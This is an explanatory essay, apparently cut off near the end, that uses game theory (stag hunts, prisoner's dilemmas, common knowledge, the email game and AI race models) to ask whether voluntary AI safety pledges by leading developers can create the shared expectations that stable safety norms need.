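# Whether voluntary AI safety commitments create the common knowledge that stable norms need

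## The pledges and the question they raise

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that develop advanced AI to follow safety practices that no law requires at the time. Since 2023, the leading developers have made such promises to the Biden White House, at an international summit in Seoul, in their own policies and, in September 2026, in an accord with President Trump. These companies are also rivals. Testing a model for longer, or holding it back, gives competitors time to get ahead, so how careful a company is willing to be depends partly on how careful it expects the others to be. If every leading developer publicly promises to be careful, does each have reason to expect that the others will be?

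The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) recounts David Hume's 1740 argument that people keep up a mutually beneficial convention only while they know what behaviour to expect from one another. If Hume was right, competitors who all approve of a costly safety practice will still keep it up only while each expects the others to do the same.

### The main pledges since 2023

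- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House, in the fact sheet that AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, to test their systems before release with the help of independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do.
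- 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability made the same promises, "an important bridge to government action" in the words of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- September 2023 onwards: developers, Anthropic first, began to publish safety frameworks, which are a company's own policies on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do on reaching them; the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve.
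- 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu agreed to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which each sets thresholds of intolerable risk, publishes a safety framework and, in the extreme, does not develop or deploy a model that it cannot keep below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.
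- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the 2026 Accord), a one-page promise of internal and outside checks that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have made every kind of pledge on this list, while other serious competitors have made none. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found these commitments close to the Seoul text and in places identical. But the Seoul text centres on red lines and what a company does when it reaches one, and the Chinese text gives more room to data security and open-source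 models. The other companies that any one developer has to consider therefore include some that made similar promises to a different audience.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* states that where the 2023 pledges mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company concerned. The companies intended the pledges to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Each company made its promises to the government and the public. None of the eight commitments depends on what another signatory does, and only one, a promise to set up or join a forum for sharing information and developing common standards, deals directly with relations among the companies. If the pledges affect what the companies expect of one another, they do so mostly as a side effect.

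The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy is the most demanding item in any of the shared texts, and the one that would most harm a company that kept it alone. A company that stops while its competitors carry on falls behind, and perhaps does little for anyone's safety.

### Games, conventions and norms

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They call such a situation a game and describe it by its players, the options open to each player, and numerical payoffs that represent how much each player values each outcome. An equilibrium is a combination of choices where no player would gain by changing their own choice alone.

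An example from the philosopher Bart Geurts (2024) illustrates the difference between mutual and common knowledge. Betty is coming to town tomorrow and can tell Fred and Barney in two ways. If she emails each man separately, both know that she is coming, but each may think that only he knows. This is mutual knowledge, in which everyone in a group knows a fact but may not know that the others know it. If she writes one message to both of them, her visit becomes common knowledge, meaning that Fred knows that Barney knows, Barney knows that Fred knows that he knows, and so on without end.

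Now suppose Fred and Barney each want to meet Betty at the station café, but only if the other comes too. Both going and both staying home are equilibria. After two separate emails, Fred has no particular reason to think Barney will go, even though Barney has had the same news. After the joint email, Fred knows that Barney knows about the visit, but he still doesn't know whether Barney will go.

Suppose they do all go, and from then on they meet in the same café whenever Betty visits. They now have a convention, which is a regular way of acting that each person prefers to follow provided that enough others do. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is arguably still the standard view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). For Lewis, a convention solves a coordination problem that has more than one workable solution, so another café would have worked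 just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention explains that Lewis designed his theory so that conventions don't require explicit or even tacit agreement. A pledge is one way to create the expectations a convention depends on, but it is neither necessary for a convention nor the same thing as one.

If Fred and Barney also think that each of them ought to turn up, and whoever stays away gets a cold reception next time, they have a social norm. People follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should, and there is often a sanction for breaking it. Barney may then keep going to the café even on evenings when he would rather be at home whether or not Fred goes, which he would not do if they had only a convention.

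### Two labs, careful or fast

Two AI labs, A and B, are each about to finish a new model. Each can be careful, which means completing its safety tests and holding the model back if it fails them, or fast, which means releasing on schedule regardless. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone:

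| Stag hunt | B careful | B fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma a lab that is fast while its rival is careful gets 5 instead of 3:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B careful | B fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A fast | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In both games, each lab would rather both be careful than both race. The games differ in what a lab wants to do once it is confident that its rival will be careful.

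Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the stag hunt, A's expected payoff from being careful is 4p, since it gets 4 if B is careful and nothing otherwise. Its expected payoff from being fast is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Being careful is at least as good as being fast when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. For example, A does better by being fast when p = 0.5 (2.5 versus 2) and by being careful when p = 0.9 (3.6 versus 2.9).

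Care gets A 1 more than speed if its rival is careful (4 rather than 3) and 2 less if its rival is fast (0 rather than 2). The threshold probability is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. These payoffs are illustrative, and different ones would change the threshold. If a lone careful lab kept some customers and got 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1/2.

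B makes the same calculation about A. Suppose A is certain that B would be careful if B trusted A, but thinks there is only an even chance that B trusts A that much. Then A's p can be no higher than 1/2, and A goes fast. The labs can end up racing even if both want the careful outcome and each knows that the other wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same regress for a couple trying to find each other in a department store. Each will go to a given floor only with "sufficiently high expectations" that the other will, so each has to ask what the other expects.

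Joint care and the joint race are both equilibria of the stag hunt, and either could become a convention. An industry where everyone races because they expect the others to is as stable, in this sense, as one where everyone takes care. A pledge could matter a good deal, because it only has to raise p from below 2/3 to above it.

In the prisoner's dilemma it could not matter in that way. Care still brings A 4p, but speed brings 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Speed is therefore always ahead by 2 − p, which is 2 when A is sure that B will be fast and 1 when A is sure that B will be careful. *An Alternative to the Lewisian View of Conventions* notes that joint speed is the only equilibrium when the players face a prisoner's dilemma once.

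Better information about the rival does not help either. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who would both gain from helping each other harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later sees that her neighbour, once helped, will have no reason to return the favour, so she does not help, and part of both crops rots. They fail to cooperate because each correctly predicts what the other would do.

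Changing the payoffs would help. If a lab that is fast while its rival is careful loses 2 from its payoff, through lost customers or a fine, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the stag hunt above. Each lab's best choice then depends again on what it expects the other to do. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford treats AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma and concludes that voluntary commitments will probably have to become binding rules. That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of payoff table.

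### What rivals could come to share

Even in the stag hunt, "A knows about B's pledge" can mean several things. Two developers could share knowledge of a pledge's words, their meaning, the intention behind them, or the conduct that follows, and sharing one of these does not guarantee sharing the others.

The easy part is making the wording of the pledges common knowledge. The White House and Seoul texts are public, with the signatories' names attached, so every signatory can assume that the others have read them, as with Betty's joint email.

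It is harder to establish what the pledges mean, because the texts leave much of that to each company. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 set different ones for biological weapons. A model reached OpenAI's "High" level if it gave a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, relative to the tools available in 2021. It reached Google DeepMind's lowest level if it helped poorly or moderately resourced actors in a way that added expected harm "at severe scale". A model could plausibly cross one threshold and not the other, in which case two companies that both kept their word would do different things.

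All twelve companies in the same comparison had signed the Seoul text, which promises not to develop or deploy models in extreme cases. Yet METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. These four may have read the promise as covering only deployment, or they may not yet have written conditions for development. A rival could not tell which from the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly finds that commitments across the frameworks are vague enough that outsiders struggle to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it has kept its promises.

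A company may also understand a pledge just as its rivals do but not intend to keep it, or intend to keep it only while that requires little sacrifice. Outsiders cannot tell from a signature what the company intends. Wildeford points out that companies can withdraw from a voluntary commitment at any time, for any reason, with few immediate repercussions, so a company that does not intend to keep a pledge can sign it about as easily as one that does.

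Companies can also see only part of what their rivals do. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, and eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). It is harder to check whether a company cut a test short the week before a launch. The Seoul text lets signatories withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies especially want to keep such information from competitors.

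In the stag hunt calculation, p is the probability that the rival will be careful, so only conduct enters directly. The words, the meaning and the intention matter to A as evidence of what B will do, and small doubts can combine into a large one. Suppose A has read B's pledge and thinks it 90% likely that B means by it what A would mean. If so, A thinks it 90% likely that B intends to keep it, and if B does intend to, 80% likely that B will keep it when a launch date is at stake. If B goes fast whenever any of these fails, A's probability that B will be careful is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.648. This is just under 2/3, so A does slightly better by being fast.

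## How much shared knowledge a convention needs

Each lab in the stag hunt has to consider what the other expects, what the other thinks it expects, and so on, and it isn't obvious how many of these levels a convention needs. David Lewis built common knowledge into his definition of a convention, which requires infinitely many. The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks this was a mistake and that most conventions work without any common knowledge.

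### Lewis's definition

Lewis's *Convention* (1969) deals with regularities in behaviour, such as driving on the right, among people who keep facing the same situation. A regularity is a convention if three things are true, and are also common knowledge among those people:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform to it.
3. Everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity is a "coordination equilibrium" in it.

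Lewis defined a coordination equilibrium as a combination of choices where nobody would have been better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. An ordinary equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one's own choice. In the stag hunt, joint care meets Lewis's stricter definition, but joint racing doesn't, because each lab would get 3 instead of 2 if its rival alone switched to care. Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, calls this part of the definition eccentric. He prefers the economist Thomas Schelling's view that a convention is whatever steers people to one equilibrium when a game has several. An industry-wide race can also be a convention in Schelling's sense.

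The common knowledge clause excludes some odd cases. In one, every driver in a town keeps right only because the others do, but each believes the others do it from blind habit and would carry on whatever happened. The three numbered conditions all hold, yet every driver is wrong about why the others keep right.

### Reasons to believe

A human mind arguably cannot hold an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, an objection that *Reasoning with reasons* (Vromen, 2023) takes seriously. Lewis avoided it by referring to what people have reason to believe, whether or not they actually believe it.

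The philosopher Stephen Schiffer gave the example of two people, here called Fred and Barney, dining opposite each other with a conspicuous candle between them. The seating arrangement gives Fred reason to believe that there is a candle and that Barney can see the same arrangement. If Fred has reason to think that Barney draws the same conclusions from it as he does, Fred has reason to believe that Barney has reason to believe that there is a candle. Barney can reason the same way about Fred, and Fred can work that out too, which yields the next level, and so on without end. Lewis called a state of affairs like this a basis for common knowledge.

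The argument needs Fred and Barney to share what Lewis called inductive standards and background information, so that the arrangement indicates the same things to both. Vromen points out that Lewis never proved that the next level follows from this. Cubitt and Sugden (2003) filled this gap in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*. In their reconstruction, Fred has reason to believe something if it is true within the logic of reasoning he accepts, which covers both what he observes and what he can infer. They assume that if the arrangement indicates something to Fred, he has reason to believe that it indicates the same to Barney.

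Vromen objects that a consistent logic leaves no room for conflicting reasons, which people often have. For example, people had reason to think Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and reason to think he wasn't because he was a Republican. Vromen's own version treats reasons as evidence that people can combine, but it still needs the assumption that the evidence indicates the same things to everyone.

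That assumption is safer for a candle, which looks much the same from both sides of a table, than for a sentence. Two people can read the same sentence, see each other reading it, and take it to mean different things, in which case they may have common knowledge only of the words.

Lewis thought that people form only the first few levels of actual belief. He described the series as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". He also came to regret the name "common knowledge", since people can have all these reasons to believe something false.

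### Aumann's definition

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) defines common knowledge in a way that can be checked on a diagram. The diagram shows every way the world might be, and each one is called a state. A person's partition groups together the states that they cannot tell apart. They know something is true if it is true in every state of the group that contains the actual state.

Cards can illustrate a partition from Aumann's paper. A dealer draws the 1 from four cards numbered 1 to 4. Fred learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Barney learns only whether it is the 4.

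| | Cards he cannot tell apart |
| --- | --- |
| Fred | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| Barney | {1, 2, 3} and {4} |

Both men know that the card isn't the 4. Fred also knows that Barney knows this, because Barney would know it whether the card was the 1 or the 2. But as far as Barney can tell, the card could be the 3, and then Fred would know only that it was the 3 or the 4. So Barney doesn't know that Fred knows the card isn't the 4, and therefore it isn't common knowledge.

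Aumann's general method is to start at the true state, move to every state that either person groups with it, and repeat from each new state. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every state reached this way. From the 1, Barney's group leads to the 3, and from the 3, Fred's group leads to the 4. Every card can be reached, so the two men have common knowledge only that the card is one of the four.

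When asked how likely it is that the card is a 1 or a 4, Fred answers 1/2 and Barney answers 1/3. They disagree even though they started from the same odds and each can work out the other's answer. Aumann proved that they could not disagree in this way if their answers were common knowledge, but here one level of that knowledge is missing.

The method also assumes that both men know the whole table. If Barney had no idea what Fred could learn, he could not work out what Fred knows.

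### Two labs and a lost email

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the electronic mail game, which shows how much a missing level of knowledge can disrupt coordination. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, tell the story with two generals, each of whom wants to attack only if the other does, but it works just as well with the two labs.

Labs A and B have the stag hunt payoffs, so each must be at least 2/3 sure that the other will be careful before care is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safety test they would use is worthless, and only A will find out whether it is. If the test works, the stag hunt payoffs still apply, but if it is worthless, a careful lab gets 0 whatever its rival does, so both labs do better by being fast.

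When A finds that the test works, its computer automatically emails B's. B's computer automatically confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε, say 1%, of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. The labs then choose.

- **B has received nothing.** Either the test is worthless (probability 0.1) or it works and A's email got lost (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009). B is 92% sure that the test is worthless, in which case A will be fast. B goes fast.
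- **A has sent its first email and heard nothing back.** Either the email got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that A's own email got lost is therefore ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε), which simplifies to 1/(2 − ε), or 50.25%. If B received nothing, B will be fast. A can be at most 49.75% sure that B will be careful, and it needs 66.7%. A goes fast.
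- **B has confirmed A's email and heard nothing more.** Either B's confirmation got lost or A's answer to it did. By the same sum, B thinks it 50.25% likely that its confirmation got lost, which would leave A waiting for a first reply and going fast. B goes fast.

The same reasoning applies to every later message, so neither lab ever chooses care. Ten emails in a row arrive 90% of the time. When they do, both labs know that the test works, know that the other knows, and so on for several more levels, but they still race. A more reliable network doesn't help, because 1/(2 − ε) approaches one half as ε shrinks but always stays above it. If messages could never get lost, the labs would have common knowledge that the test works, and joint care would be an equilibrium again.

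Suppose instead that one owner ran both labs. The owner could order A to be careful whenever the test works, and B to be careful whenever it gets A's first email. If the test works, this plan fails only when that email gets lost, which happens 1% of the time. Two independent labs won't stick to the plan. When A hears nothing back, it thinks it would slightly more likely than not be the only careful lab, and it would rather B took that risk. Morris and Shin show that the problem goes away if the labs can either bind themselves to a plan before the messages start, or if each suffers as much when the other is careful alone as when it is careful alone itself.

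In a variant of the game, every message arrives but the delay varies. A's email reaches B either at once or a day later, with equal probability, and neither lab knows which. Each lab wants to be careful only while the other is. On the first day that B might have started, A thinks there is an even chance that it has. That is below the 2/3 A needs, so A waits one more day. B reasons the same way about A and also waits until it is sure. Each plans to start only after the other has, and no pair of start dates satisfies both plans, so Morris and Shin conclude that neither lab ever starts.

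### Being sure enough

Morris and Shin remark that generals would have to be very foolish to set up such a system of confirmations. Suppose instead that A's computer sends one email and B's sends nothing back. If the test works, A is 99% sure that B has the email, and if B has it, B knows that the test works and that A knows it too. It is now an equilibrium for both labs to be careful. Having less information than before helps because A is no longer waiting for a reply, so it doesn't take silence as a sign that B may have missed its message.

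*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced common p-belief in the form that game theorists use. Something is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. When a single email is sent and arrives, it is common 0.99-belief that the test works, but with the automatic confirmations it is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many messages get through.

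The required p depends on the payoffs. Morris and Shin give their generals a gain of 1 from a joint attack and a loss of M from attacking alone. A joint attack is possible once it is common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared, with p equal to M/(M + 1). The labs gain 1 from joint care and lose 2 from lone care, so their threshold is 2/3. If they lost 9 from lone care instead, p would have to be 0.9. Reaching the threshold makes joint care possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both labs being fast is still an equilibrium.

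The definition of common p-belief refers to what *everyone* believes, so each lab must assign probability at least p to all the labs believing something, not just to each lab believing it. A person can think each of two things 60% likely without thinking it 60% likely that both are true. Checking each lab's chain separately (A believes it, A believes that B believes it, A believes that B believes that A believes it) can therefore show high confidence at every step even when there is no common p-belief. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, constructs cases where the separate chains almost always hold at a probability as close to 1 as one likes, while common belief fails even at a level just above one half.

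*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) finds that two players can also coordinate through a mediator who informs both in the same way, if messages seldom fail. Suppose a mediator emails two labs separately, each lab knows that the mediator is writing to both, and each email has a 1% chance of getting lost. A lab that gets its email is then 99% sure that the other got one too. Betty's separate emails to Fred and Barney did much less to create shared knowledge, because neither man knew that she was writing to the other.

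Another remedy is to reduce what a lab loses by being careful alone. Suppose it gets 1.5, which is 0.5 less than it would get by racing. The threshold falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 1/3. A's 49.75% now exceeds the threshold, so joint care is possible even with the endless confirmations. Morris and Shin report a general result for thresholds p below one half. If the parties start from the same prior probabilities, something that is true with probability 1 − d is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − d(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), however badly they communicate. With d = 10% and p = 1/3, that is at least 80%. The quality of the messages therefore matters much less once a lab loses little enough by being careful alone.

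Common p-belief fails in one important kind of case. For example, two friends meet every weekend on a main street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Each can choose any point on the street and wants above all to be where the other is. They also prefer the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet. One of them sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with probability ε.

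The friend who sees the weather should stand at a weighted average of the two places the other might be, with weight 1 − ε on the place that matches the weather. The distance between this friend's dry-day and wet-day spots is then (1 − 2ε) times the distance between the other friend's two spots. The other friend hedges in the same way, so the distance between their two spots is also (1 − 2ε) times the distance between the first friend's. Both can be true only if both distances are zero. The friends therefore meet at the same spot in all weathers, however good the forecast.

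Morris and Shin report that Shin and Williamson (1996), in *How Much Common Belief Is Necessary for a Convention?*, give a general proof that when people choose from a continuum of actions, their convention can respond only to events that are common knowledge whenever they happen. With a finite list of actions, some level of common belief p below 1 is always enough to preserve an equilibrium in which each player does strictly better by conforming, although p may need to be very high. A rule that requires one definite act therefore needs less shared knowledge than a rule that requires people to adjust by degrees to circumstances they see differently.

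### Precedent and adaptation

Binmore's main objection to Lewis is that common knowledge hardly ever occurs in a large society. In the standard formal theory, something becomes common knowledge only through a public event, one that cannot happen without everybody knowing it has happened. Millions of drivers, the speakers of a language and the people who accept gold as payment all have conventions, even though they cannot share such an event. Binmore concludes that common knowledge should not be part of the definition of a convention, and doubts that replacing it with common p-belief would solve the problem. The objection is much weaker for a small group whose members can all attend the same event.

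Binmore also rejects the usual lesson of the email game. He and Larry Samuelson studied a version where players choose whether to confirm a message. For any positive number of messages, this version has an equilibrium where the players act together once that many have arrived. Friends who text "coffee at noon?" and "OK" are in one of the better equilibria, while Binmore thinks dinner guests who spend half an hour exchanging assurances before they leave are in one of the worse ones.

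The question isn't entirely settled, since *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing and more players, and may hold when players can decide whether to communicate. But because the result depends so much on who confirms what, it is poor evidence that conventions in general need common knowledge.

If people's expectations don't come from common knowledge, the obvious alternative is experience. Hume's example was two men rowing a boat, who fall into a rhythm without promising each other anything. The philosopher Brian Skyrms and the economist H. Peyton Young have built theories of convention on this kind of adjustment, in which people respond to the behaviour they have encountered and need no beliefs about what anyone knows. Lewis is arguably a forerunner of this approach. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* credits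 him with starting the analysis of games that members of a population play repeatedly, which became a key part of evolutionary game theory.

The two labs can illustrate how precedent works. Suppose A thinks B has a fixed but unknown probability of making each release carefully, and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After B has made k careful releases and f fast ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives (k + 1)/(k + f + 2) as A's probability that the next will be careful. This probability is at least 2/3 when k is at least 2f + 1. B therefore needs one careful release if it has made no fast ones, three if it has made one, and eleven if it has made five.

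Here A only has to watch what B does, without thinking about B's beliefs. But each lab starts by giving the other a one-half chance of being careful, which is below the threshold, so both begin by racing, and every round gives each more evidence that the other races. Something outside the process has to produce the first careful releases. A lab might accept the loss for a while, or being careful might put it at little disadvantage in the early rounds.

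An experiment that Binmore describes shows both the influence of precedent and its limits. He and his colleagues at the University of Michigan had people play a bargaining game for money. Two players each demand a share. If both demands can be met together, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Many divisions are equilibria, so the players need a convention to choose one. In this version, the players were also unsure exactly which demands could be met together, which narrowed the range of exact equilibria.

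Each group first played ten rounds against opponents they knew were robots. The researchers had programmed the robots to converge on one of four divisions, including an egalitarian one and a utilitarian one that maximised the total. Group members then played thirty rounds against randomly chosen people from their own group, starting out as the robots had trained them to play. Every group ended at an exact equilibrium, which varied between groups, and players tended to call their own group's equilibrium the fair outcome. Binmore says that nothing had a chance to become common knowledge in this set-up.

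This is good evidence that people can sustain a convention without common knowledge, but weaker evidence about how conventions begin, since the robots provided the precedent. The egalitarian and utilitarian groups started from only approximate equilibria, where nobody could gain as much as a dime by doing something else, yet the players still drifted away from them. A precedent that is even slightly against people's interests may not last unless something else sustains it.

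### Conventions and social norms

Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms suggests what else might. Unlike a convention, a social norm can get people to follow a rule that each would gain by breaking, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, set out the two beliefs on which people's willingness to conform depends:

- an empirical expectation, which is the belief that others will follow the rule;
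- a normative expectation, which is the belief that others think one ought to follow it.

The preference to conform is conditional on having both expectations. Someone who loses them goes back to acting as they would have without the rule. Bicchieri argues that this is how a norm turns a game with a conflict of interest into a coordination game.

A fine of 2 for racing while the rival is careful would turn the labs' prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt. A norm can do the same without an outside enforcer. The people running a lab have to expect the rival to be careful, think the rival believes they should be careful too, and dislike breaking the rule as much as they would dislike the fine. They still need to be 2/3 sure that the rival will be careful. If they come to expect it to race, they no longer mind racing themselves, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

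People can hold one of the two expectations without the other. Everyone in an industry might agree that companies ought to delay risky releases, and know that the others agree, while nobody expects anyone to do it. On Bicchieri's account, they would then not follow the norm, however sincerely they agreed with it. A norm can also persist when hardly anyone likes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes norms as equilibria that rest on self-fulfilling expectations, and notes that many are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

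Bicchieri's definition doesn't require common knowledge. It includes normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people believe, but no further levels of beliefs about beliefs. People may need those further levels to form normative expectations, especially when the rule is new and they have never seen anyone follow it.

### Which standard to use

Strict common knowledge is too high a standard for most purposes. People who rely on fallible messages seldom reach it, and they can usually do without it when choosing between a few definite actions. If conventions required it, most languages and currencies would not rest on conventions.

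A track record is enough to keep an existing convention going. If B has been careful in twelve of its last thirteen releases, the formula above gives a probability of 13/15, or 87%, that its next release will be careful. A can act on that without considering what B thinks about A. But a track record doesn't help labs get out of a bad convention. If two labs have raced for years, each has excellent evidence that the other will race, and if they rely only on that record, both will keep racing and their predictions will keep being correct.

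To start a new practice, then, the parties need something like common p-belief that the others will follow it, where p depends on how much a party loses if it is the only one to do so. In the stag hunt with the labs' payoffs, p is 2/3, and it could be 95% or more where a party loses a great deal by showing restraint alone. A small group can meet this demanding standard with one clear public event if its members understand the event in the same way and find it credible. The event only has to sustain their belief for the first few rounds, because after that each party will judge the others mainly by what they do. On the simple formula above, it then takes two careful releases to offset each fast one.

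## Which game AI developers are playing

Shared expectations can keep developers cautious if they are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. How much the pledges can achieve therefore depends on whether a developer would do better by moving fast even if it were sure its rivals would be cautious.

Public debate often skips this question. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. The article called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both are also true in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI, for example, would also have to prefer speeding up even if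 it knew that Anthropic, Google and the other labs had slowed down. The signatories' complaint about "intense competitive pressure" doesn't show this, since a lab in a stag hunt feels the same pressure as long as it expects the others to race.

### How a race wears down precautions

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e =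 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

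Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
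| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually make a disaster more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts resources towards speed.

Knowing more about capabilities usually makes things worse too. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind skimps on precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for the pledges, because under the 2023 White House commitments companies report on what their systems can do, and a company that publishes test results to prove its caution also shows rivals how far along it is. Knowing more about each other's caution would change nothing in this model, because at equilibrium each team already predicts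 correctly how careful the others will be, and often skimps on precautions anyway.

### What would turn a dilemma into a stag hunt

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, looked for conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Apart from trust, they named four, one for each payoff in a two-by-two table: a company does better when both companies are careful, loses less by being careful alone, gains less by being fast alone, or does worse when both race.

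In the two labs' stag hunt, moving any one of the four payoffs by 1 in the right direction lowers the trust a lab needs to cooperate from 2/3 to 1/2.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to fix. Reducing the loss for a lab that is careful alone doesn't help, because being fast alone still brings 5 and joint care only 4. Someone has to raise the payoff for joint care or lower the payoff for being fast alone. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of USB connectors. A manufacturer gains little by departing from the standard, because its product then won't fit most devices. AI has no obvious counterpart, since a model whose developer skipped the safety tests runs on the same computers and can serve the same customers.

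Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces already make those companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products. They considered these forces weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that it may not.

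### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

The 2013 model assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Several recent models drop this assumption, which changes the answer.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries racing to build AI that can substitute for human thinking on most important tasks. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both proceed at the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Whenever either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

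A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, neither wants to accelerate while the other holds back, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Both countries accelerating remains an equilibrium however large c is, because once one accelerates, the other loses c whether or not it accelerates too.

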